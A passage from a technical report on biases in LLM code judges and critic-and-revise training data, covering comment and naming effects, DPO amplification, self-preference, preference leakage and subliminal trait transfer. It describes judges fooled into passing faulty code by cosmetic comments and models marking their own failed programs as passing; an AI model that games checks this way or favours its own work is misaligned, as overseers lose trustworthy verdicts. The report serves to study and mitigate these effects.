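|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 36.9 | 49.0 | 16.5 |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2 | 49.0 | 83.3 | 41.9 |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6 | 39.2 | 46.2 | 16.5 |
| Comment implying a beginner | 79.6 | 29.0 | 49.5 | 15.1 |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5 | 17.5 | 24.5 | 7.0 |
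| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3 | 44.6 | 50.0 | 18.1 |
| One unused function | 77.7 | 32.8 | 44.4 | 17.2 |

A two-word comment at the top of a program made Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the Critic-Evol critic, accept far more programs, both correct and incorrect. Its overall accuracy rose from 66% to 71%, because without the comment it had rejected half of the correct programs. GPT-4o was already lenient, and the same comment lowered its accuracy from 74% to 72%. The comment mainly changed how strict the judges were, much as asking for a fix did in Jin and Chen's experiment.

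Comments that misdescribe the task had the largest effect on GPT-4o. A careful reviewer would object to these comments, so they are not purely cosmetic, but the programs still did what the task required. Across all the languages, the comments shifted GPT-4o's scores by an average of 20.8 points and the smaller GPT-4o mini's by 16.1, so larger models weren't necessarily steadier.

The results for variable names are odd, because random 24-letter names can only make code harder for a person to read. Moon and colleagues tested this further with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, using random names of 1 to 48 characters. One-letter names made the judge slightly stricter. Names of two or more letters made it more lenient than the original, meaningful names did, and the effect grew with length.

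Adding enough unused functions had a similar effect, though adding just one had opposite effects on different judges. Adding eight lengthened the average correct program from about 330 characters to about 1,940. Gemini's acceptance rate rose from 80% to 89% for correct programs and from 37% to 53% for faulty ones. The added functions made the programs both longer and seemingly more complex, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity.

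These biases could affect critic-and-revise data before anyone trains on it. Stripping comments from the finished pairs protects the trained model, but by then the critic has already read them. A confident comment in the draft may lead the critic to miss a fault it would otherwise have found.

Changes to the code's structure can also alter verdicts. Crupi and colleagues started with 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both accepted. They made one small change to each, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, swapping two independent statements, renaming a variable or adding a useless line. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. By comparison, it rejected 97% of the Python functions in which the researchers had planted a bug. They don't report asking it again about the unchanged functions, so some of the reversals may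 be ordinary inconsistency, particularly as the sample included only functions it had just accepted.

More recently, Shen and colleagues confirmed that names matter, though they tested comprehension rather than judging. They replaced the names in programs with placeholders such as `var0`, or with names from an unrelated program. Models generally did worse as the names became less informative or misleading, and their answers often shifted towards what the misleading names suggested. In one task, models decided whether a program matched a short description, much as a critic compares a draft with the instruction. The models included Llama 3 70B, which is the Critic-Evol critic. The effect persisted when the researchers changed the prompts or fine-tuned the models, but it was smaller in a task where nearby code made the answer clear.

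A judge may even favour a program because it is labelled a revision. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) had judges compare two programs and, without changing the code, added a note describing the first as "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the second as the original draft. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the right program.

| Task | First program right, no note | With note | Second program right, no note | With note |
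|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 67.5 | 76.7 | 75.4 | 65.5 |
| Repairing code | 74.4 | 84.0 | 79.8 | 67.5 |

The note made the judge more likely to prefer the supposed revision, whether or not it was right. These numbers warrant some caution, because the paper's overall scores for a GPT judge equal the Qwen3-4B scores plus a fixed amount for each task, which separate measurements would not produce. Still, hiding the labels has no drawback, so a developer who uses a second model to check a critic's revisions shouldn't tell it which program is the revision, and should show it each pair in both orders.

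All of these judges are from 2025 or earlier, except the GPT model whose scores are unreliable. Newer models made far fewer mistakes when reviewing chip designs, so they may also be harder to sway. None of the tests changed only a program's layout, such as its spacing or line breaks.

### How training can amplify a style gap

A judge biased toward comments gives some wrong verdicts. A generator trained on preference pairs can develop a similar bias that is much stronger than the one in the pairs. Geng and colleagues showed this with an arbitrary feature, the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 headings before they trained it on answers with fixed numbers of headings.

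| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |
| SFT | 9 headings | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headings | – | 2.9 |

After DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had more headings than the rejected one, the model turned nearly every word into a heading, even though no answer in the pairs had more than three. The two control runs show that the difference in headings between the two answers caused this. When both answers had three headings, almost nothing changed, and when the chosen answer had fewer, the headings nearly disappeared. Training the model to imitate answers with three headings reduced the number it wrote, as expected, because it had been writing six.

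A simplified calculation shows why DPO overshoots. Suppose that the model learns a rule under which each extra heading multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{\theta}$, apart from a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. For an answer with $k$ headings, the change in log-probability is then $\theta k + c$. In a pair with three headings against two, the constant cancels and the margin is

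$$m = \beta\,(3\theta - 2\theta) = \beta\theta$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\theta$ at 1, the margin is only 0.1, and the loss has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.64. But the same $\theta$ already makes an answer with nine headings $e^{6}$, or about 400, times more likely relative to one with three. The loss keeps falling as $\theta$ grows, and pairs with two and three headings contain no example of an answer with too many headings. If both answers have three headings, $\theta$ drops out of the margin, which matches the result of the control run.

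A critic that always makes the same cosmetic change could create this kind of gap in code. If it shortens nearly every draft, the generator could lower its loss just by writing shorter programs, as with the surface features that Curci and colleagues describe. The generator might then write programs shorter than any of the critic's revisions and leave out necessary checks. Similarly, if the critic tends to add comments, the generator could end up commenting every line. A habit such as replacing a counting loop with `Counter`, as in the `get_all_words` record, is harder to exaggerate within one program, but the generator could apply it to tasks where it doesn't belong.

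The effect would probably be weaker than in the heading experiment. A critic also fixes bugs, and different drafts need different changes, so a cosmetic habit would explain only part of the difference between draft and revision. Geng and colleagues did not run the heading experiment on code, and Liu and colleagues trained no code generator, so neither study shows that training a code generator amplifies a critic's cosmetic habit. A developer could check for this risk before training by counting how often the revision is shorter, has more comments or uses longer names than the draft. Counting the same features in the generator's output after training would show whether the gap had grown.

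### Remedies

Stripping comments has the most direct support, at least for preference models. Both CodeFavor models had their highest average when neither the training data nor the test programs contained comments. For a code generator, removing comments from both answers leaves DPO with no difference in comments to amplify. But a loss with an SFT term would teach the generator to imitate the stripped revisions and stop commenting its code. Stripping comments also doesn't address differences in names or length.

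Giving each pair one named criterion doesn't make a model ignore surface features. In the comment test, the prompt for the correctness pairs named correctness as the criterion, yet adding comments to the test programs still lowered the scores of the models trained without comments by 4 to 6 points. The criterion is more useful for sorting the data, for example to limit the share of pairs about conciseness.

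Liu and colleagues did not test their prompt's instruction to ignore trivial points in a controlled experiment, so its effect is unknown. The instruction can't prevent rewrites like the one of `get_all_words`, because the prompt lists a lack of conciseness as a significant weakness. Removing that item from the list would more directly keep working code from being rejected for its style, but it would also remove pairs that some developers want.

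The evidence for length limits is indirect. The length filter that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used mostly caught misunderstood tasks, so it did not test style. Limiting the length difference within each pair would also leave a consistent bias. If every revision is 5% shorter than its draft, all the pairs pass the limit, and the shorter answer is always the chosen one.

A developer could deal with that problem by balancing the direction of the change, such as by selecting pairs so that the revision is longer than the draft about as often as it is shorter. In the heading experiment, reversing the pairs reversed the effect, so mixing both directions should largely cancel it. ProSec's second set of pairs did something similar for security repairs.

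Moon and colleagues tried asking judges for test cases before the verdict. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, this cut the average shift caused by the six changes from 8.4 to 4.1 points for faulty programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 for correct ones. It also lowered accuracy on the unaltered programs from 71.6% to 66.8%.

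## Whether a critic's hidden biases reach the student

A developer can count the comments in a set of revisions, but other biases are harder to see. A model may favor code that it or a related model wrote. A model trained on another model's output can also pick up preferences that are never mentioned in the text. Both effects depend on how closely the models are related, so a developer has to consider the relationships among the draft model, the critic, the student (the model trained on the revisions) and any model that later grades the student.

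### Self-preference and good judgment

A judge that often picks its own program may be biased, or it may be the better programmer. To separate these explanations, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on tasks with checkable answers, including the programming benchmark MBPP+. Models that wrote better code were also better judges of it, with a correlation of 0.90. When exactly one answer was right and a large Qwen or Llama model chose its own, that choice was correct 81% to 89% of the time on MBPP+ and a test of factual knowledge. But when a large model's own program failed and the other one worked, the model still chose its own roughly 50% to 75% of the time.

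Where no tests exist, researchers need another measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a judge gives its own answers with a "gold" judgment that stands in for their true quality, and counts only the excess as bias.

Even a judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a right one may not be favouring itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that the judge failed to solve that task, so any model's wrong answer might have fooled it. They measured the probability of this preference, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. The table gives results for five of the 11 judges they tested on MBPP+.

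| Judge | Probability of preferring its own wrong program | Excess over other models' wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15.3% | 0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | 1.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.8% | 6.5 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41.0% | 8.4 points |

Llama 3.1 70B, for example, preferred its own wrong programs 37.8% of the time, but it also preferred other models' wrong programs about 31% of the time. Across all nine datasets, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. On code, seven of the 11 judges still had a statistically significant excess of 1 to 10 points.

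If the problem is mostly that the task is too hard for the critic, an unrelated critic of equal skill won't help much. The small excess also fits the Critic-Evol test of draft and critic sizes, where a critic reviewing its own drafts passed only slightly more of them.

Evidence from newer models suggests a larger effect. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether programs passed individual LiveCodeBench tests (5,685 tests across 177 problems). They counted how often each judge marked a failed test as passed. The ratio of a judge's rate for its own programs to its average rate for unrelated models' programs is 1 if the judge treats both alike.

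The ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 1.7 for Claude Haiku. But it was close to 1 for the two larger Gemma models and 0.8 for the largest Qwen model, so not every judge has this bias. Pombal and colleagues report similar results for programs by other models in the judge's family.

GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because 97% of its verdicts were correct. If it wrongly passed 1% of other models' failures, for example, a ratio of 20 would mean that it wrongly passed 20% of its own. A strong programmer's failures may also be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and to zero in the easiest.

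However, they measured difficulty by the average accuracy of all 12 judges. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when it writes a program, it may misread the problem in the same way when it judges that program, and the ratio would then be high even if GPT-5 did not favour its own work. A developer who wants a critic to find faults in drafts has the same reason to use a different model whether the cause is favouritism or a repeated misreading.

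### Visible style as a source of self-preference

A judge can also favour its own code because it likes a style it happens to write in. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) had pairs of models judge which of their two programs was better, without telling them who had written each one. A third model judged the same programs. If one program really is better, all three models should tend to choose it, so any remaining difference between their choices reflects the judges.

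Only one of the four pairs of models tested showed clear self-preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own program over DeepSeek-V3's in 75.2% of cases, while DeepSeek-V3 chose Claude's program in 64.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in 63.4%. The difference was about the same on just the tasks where both programs passed the tests or both failed. DeepSeek-V3, whose code is terse, preferred the other model's program in every pairing.

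Claude Haiku's preference seems to be mostly a preference for documented code. When only one of the two programs had a docstring (a description at the top of a function), it chose that program 84% of the time. It also chose the documented program 76% of the time when judging Gemini against DeepSeek, where neither program was its own. When Barkhordar and Thapa removed docstrings, comments and type hints, renamed local variables and standardised the layout, Claude's advantage of 11.8 points over the neutral judge became a disadvantage of 1.1 points.

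This self-preference is therefore partly the same problem as the visible style preferences already described, so stripping comments should reduce it. Crupi and colleagues also found that GPT-4-turbo had only a slight tendency to overrate its own Java code compared with other models' code.

Telling a judge who wrote an answer can bias its score. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, studied a task other than coding and found no self-preference when the judges didn't know the source. The judges scored an answer higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, regardless of who wrote it. A developer who asks a model to review its own draft should therefore not tell it that the draft is its own.

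### Preference leakage

Self-preference can distort an evaluation even if the judge has had no previous exposure to the student. A student trained on a critic's revisions may start to write like the critic. If the critic or a related model then grades the student, it may give a higher grade because of the resemblance. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Preference Leakage* and measured it on general chat questions, some of which were about programming.

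They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained copies of a base model to imitate each set of answers, which produced three students that differed only in their teacher. Finally, the teachers judged the students against one another. For students $i$ and $j$, let $W_{ij}$ be the percentage of comparisons that student $i$ wins when the teacher of student $j$ is the judge. The advantage that student $i$ gets from its own teacher is

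$$\frac{W_{ii} - \overline{W}_i}{\overline{W}_i} \qquad \text{where} \qquad \overline{W}_i = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}$$

and the leakage score is the average of this figure for the two students. It measures how much the two judges disagree in favour of their own students.

With Mistral 7B as the base model, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. If the two students were equally good and the two judges equally biased, each judge would pick its own student in about 62% of comparisons. A developer could easily mistake that win rate for real progress.

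Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data.

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training data | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers to different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo | 8.9% |
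| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.8% |

The second and third rows show that the bias persists through an extra generation of training. In those tests, a student of the judge wrote the training data for a second student, and the judge favoured that second student almost as strongly as it favoured its direct student. This makes it harder to find an independent judge, because companies often don't disclose which models' outputs they trained on.

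Choosing a judge from a different model family does not guarantee independence either. The score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero with both base models tested. This could mean that neither judge favoured its own student, or that the two judges have similar preferences and each favoured both students' styles equally. The score would be close to zero in either case, but in the second, GPT-4o would be a poor choice to grade a student of Llama 3.3.

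Style explains part of the effect. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges don't seem to recognise their students, since they were no better than chance at picking them out. But a small trained classifier identified with 82.4% accuracy which of the three students had written an answer.

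The effect was stronger on programming and writing questions than on mathematics. This makes sense for programming questions when a judge grades the answers by reading the code, since several programs can be correct and the judge can choose between them on style. If a test suite grades the answers, the judge's taste has no influence.

The effect was much weaker when the related model had only labelled the data. In one experiment, Li and colleagues first trained the students on human-written answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then chose the better of two sampled answers to each prompt, and the students learned from those choices through DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for imitation. Critic-and-revise data falls between these cases, because developers may use it with DPO but the critic writes the chosen answers. Adding an SFT term to the loss would probably bring the result closer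 to imitation.

A critic, or a closely related model, should therefore not grade a student trained on that critic's revisions. Critic-Evol's results avoid this problem because CodePrefBench's answer key doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. The AlpacaEval 2 scores that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report are more exposed to it, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the revisions and a version of GPT-4 is the judge. But training on revisions produced lower scores there than training on Llama's own judged samples, so leakage can't have dominated that comparison.

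On an instruction-following benchmark, Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference compared with a single judge, but didn't eliminate it. Most of the improvement came from including accurate judges, and less from the variety of families.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In preference leakage, the student learns a style that a classifier can detect. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. For example, a teacher model that favours cats continues lists of numbers. Researchers then train a student on the lists, which never mention cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names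 cats more often than it did before training.

Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher's trait could also pass to a student through code, even after they had filtered the data. This transfer is most consistent when the teacher and student derive from the same model, although Hu and colleagues cite a case of transfer between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

A critic that only labels answers gives the student much less to learn from, because its choice between two answers conveys at most one bit. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this is enough to pass on a bias. The student, Qwen 2.5 7B, had no special preference for any animal and wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. A second copy of the model, which had been given a preference for an animal, scored the lists. The researchers used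 these scores to select the best and worst lists, then trained the student on those pairs with DPO. As a check, they trained another student on the same pairs with the labels reversed.

The table shows the percentage of 50 questions on which the trained student gave the animal a higher probability than a control model did. A figure of 50% would mean no overall shift. For comparison, the first column of results comes from students that imitated lists written by a biased teacher.

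| Animal | Imitating a biased teacher's lists | DPO on the judge's choices | DPO with the labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 96% | 80% | 2% |
| Lion | 60% | 96% | 4% |
| Panda | 88% | 44% | 28% |

The judge's choices clearly affected the student's preference for cats and lions, and reversing the labels reversed the shift. The result for pandas was weak. The judge did not write any of the training text, so the preference must have reached the student through the judge's choice of lists.

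This setting favoured transfer because the judge scored each list by its log-likelihood under the biased model minus its log-likelihood under a neutral copy, which isolates the effect of the bias. When Magistrali and colleagues instead asked the judge to state which of two lists it preferred, transfer was weaker and often absent or in the wrong direction. A judge with a more deeply trained preference did better, but not for every animal.

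### Reinforcement learning from a judge's scores

Kim and Choi (2026) removed the subtraction in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. They calculate that subtracting a neutral judge in their experiments would remove the part of the effect that all the judges share, which is between 96% and 99.6% of it. The remainder is almost entirely the trait, which makes the trait much easier for a student to learn. Normal training doesn't subtract a neutral judge, so the trait is mixed with everything else that influences the score.

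Their students were Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. Each wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and a judge based on the same model scored them. Reinforcement learning then made the higher-scoring lists more likely. To isolate the trait, Kim and Choi trained each student twice from the same starting point, with judges that preferred different animals, and compared the results. They ran 8 to 28 such pairs in each setting.

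Kim and Choi's design had 48 settings, combining two students, two ways of creating the judge's preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two settings because the student produced too few valid lists. They found transfer in 17 of the other 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one of the 17 is likely to be a false positive. In two of the 17, they also tried giving both runs the average of the two judges' scores, and the transfer disappeared. The small difference between the judges must therefore have caused it.

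The effects were small. Where transfer was established, the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed by about 2% to 18% between paired runs. The students' written choices rarely changed. Kim and Choi checked these in 12 settings and found a shift in two, but neither shift remains statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Another 12 settings used judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, the student's view of its own manner had shifted towards the judge's preference in four settings and away from it in two. The largest change in the choices implied by the students' probabilities was one percentage point. A hidden preference can therefore affect a student without making it more like the judge.

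Transfer largely depended on the judge and student being the same model. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 valid settings where the judge came from the other family. They also detected none when they tested 8B judges from both families in eight settings where transfer had occurred before, even when the judge belonged to the student's own family. The judges' scores still reflected their preferences, but the students didn't respond to those scores in the same way.

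Kim and Choi argue that a list can accidentally increase a student's preference for an animal because of how that student's weights connect the two. A judge based on the same model tends to give high scores to lists with that effect, while a judge with the same preference but based on a different model gives high scores to different lists. The pooled results also show clearly stronger transfer from judges based on the student's own model than from those of the other family, though a small effect could still exist where none was detected.

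### From judges to critics

A critic has more ways to pass on a trait than a judge does, because it writes the chosen answer and so picks the variable names, the order of the steps and the library calls. In Critic-Evol, the revision is always the chosen answer, so the label carries no information about the critic. Any trait would have to pass through the revised text or the critic's decisions about which drafts to revise.

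Training on more of a biased model's text doesn't necessarily transfer more of its bias. In Magistrali and colleagues' table, imitating a biased teacher had a stronger effect than the judge's choices for cats and pandas, but a weaker one for lions. The task and the draft also constrain a critic's revision. A function that counts words leaves less room for arbitrary choices than a list of random numbers, although a long program leaves more room than a short function.

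Critic-Evol's draft model and critic both belong to the Llama 3 family, which matters mainly for self-preference. Subliminal learning depends on how the critic is related to the student. Three of Liu and colleagues' four students came from other families. The fourth, Llama 3 8B, is in the same family as the 70B critic but is smaller, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from a larger judge in the student's family. The risk that the Critic-Evol models picked up hidden traits from the critic therefore looks low, though Kim and Choi tested scores instead of revisions.

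The risk should be greatest when a developer makes the critic by further training the student's base model, because the two models would be closely related but the critic could have acquired traits that the student lacks. Among the systems described earlier, SEG-OPD's teacher and student come closest to this. An unmodified copy of the student is less risky as a critic because it has no different traits to pass on.

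All of this extrapolates from experiments in which researchers gave small models an exaggerated preference. Most of those preferences concerned animals, and the students wrote numbers or syllables. A commercial critic's natural biases may be weaker, or they may be spread across many kinds of answer and add up. These experiments don't show whether a bad coding habit, such as carelessness about security, would pass to the student through revisions that all look secure.

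A critic from a different family than the student is still a sensible choice because it reduces the risk of hidden transfer and is less likely to share the student's blind spots. Its revisions will look less like the student's own writing, so the student may learn more of the critic's visible style, but that is usually easier to detect than a hidden trait. If tests can't do the grading, the grader should come from a third family.

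A developer who suspects a hidden trait can borrow Kim and Choi's paired design and train the same student on revisions by two different critics. Traits that the critics share affect both students, so a difference between the students points to a difference between the critics. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, inspects the data itself by searching for a written instruction that would make a model produce it. On number lists from teachers with a favourite animal, SALVE named the animal in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 7 for the best earlier method. It also worked on real preference pairs that researchers had selected to favour a hidden instruction, which are closer to a critic's data. However, a subtle coding habit may be harder to put into words than a favourite animal.
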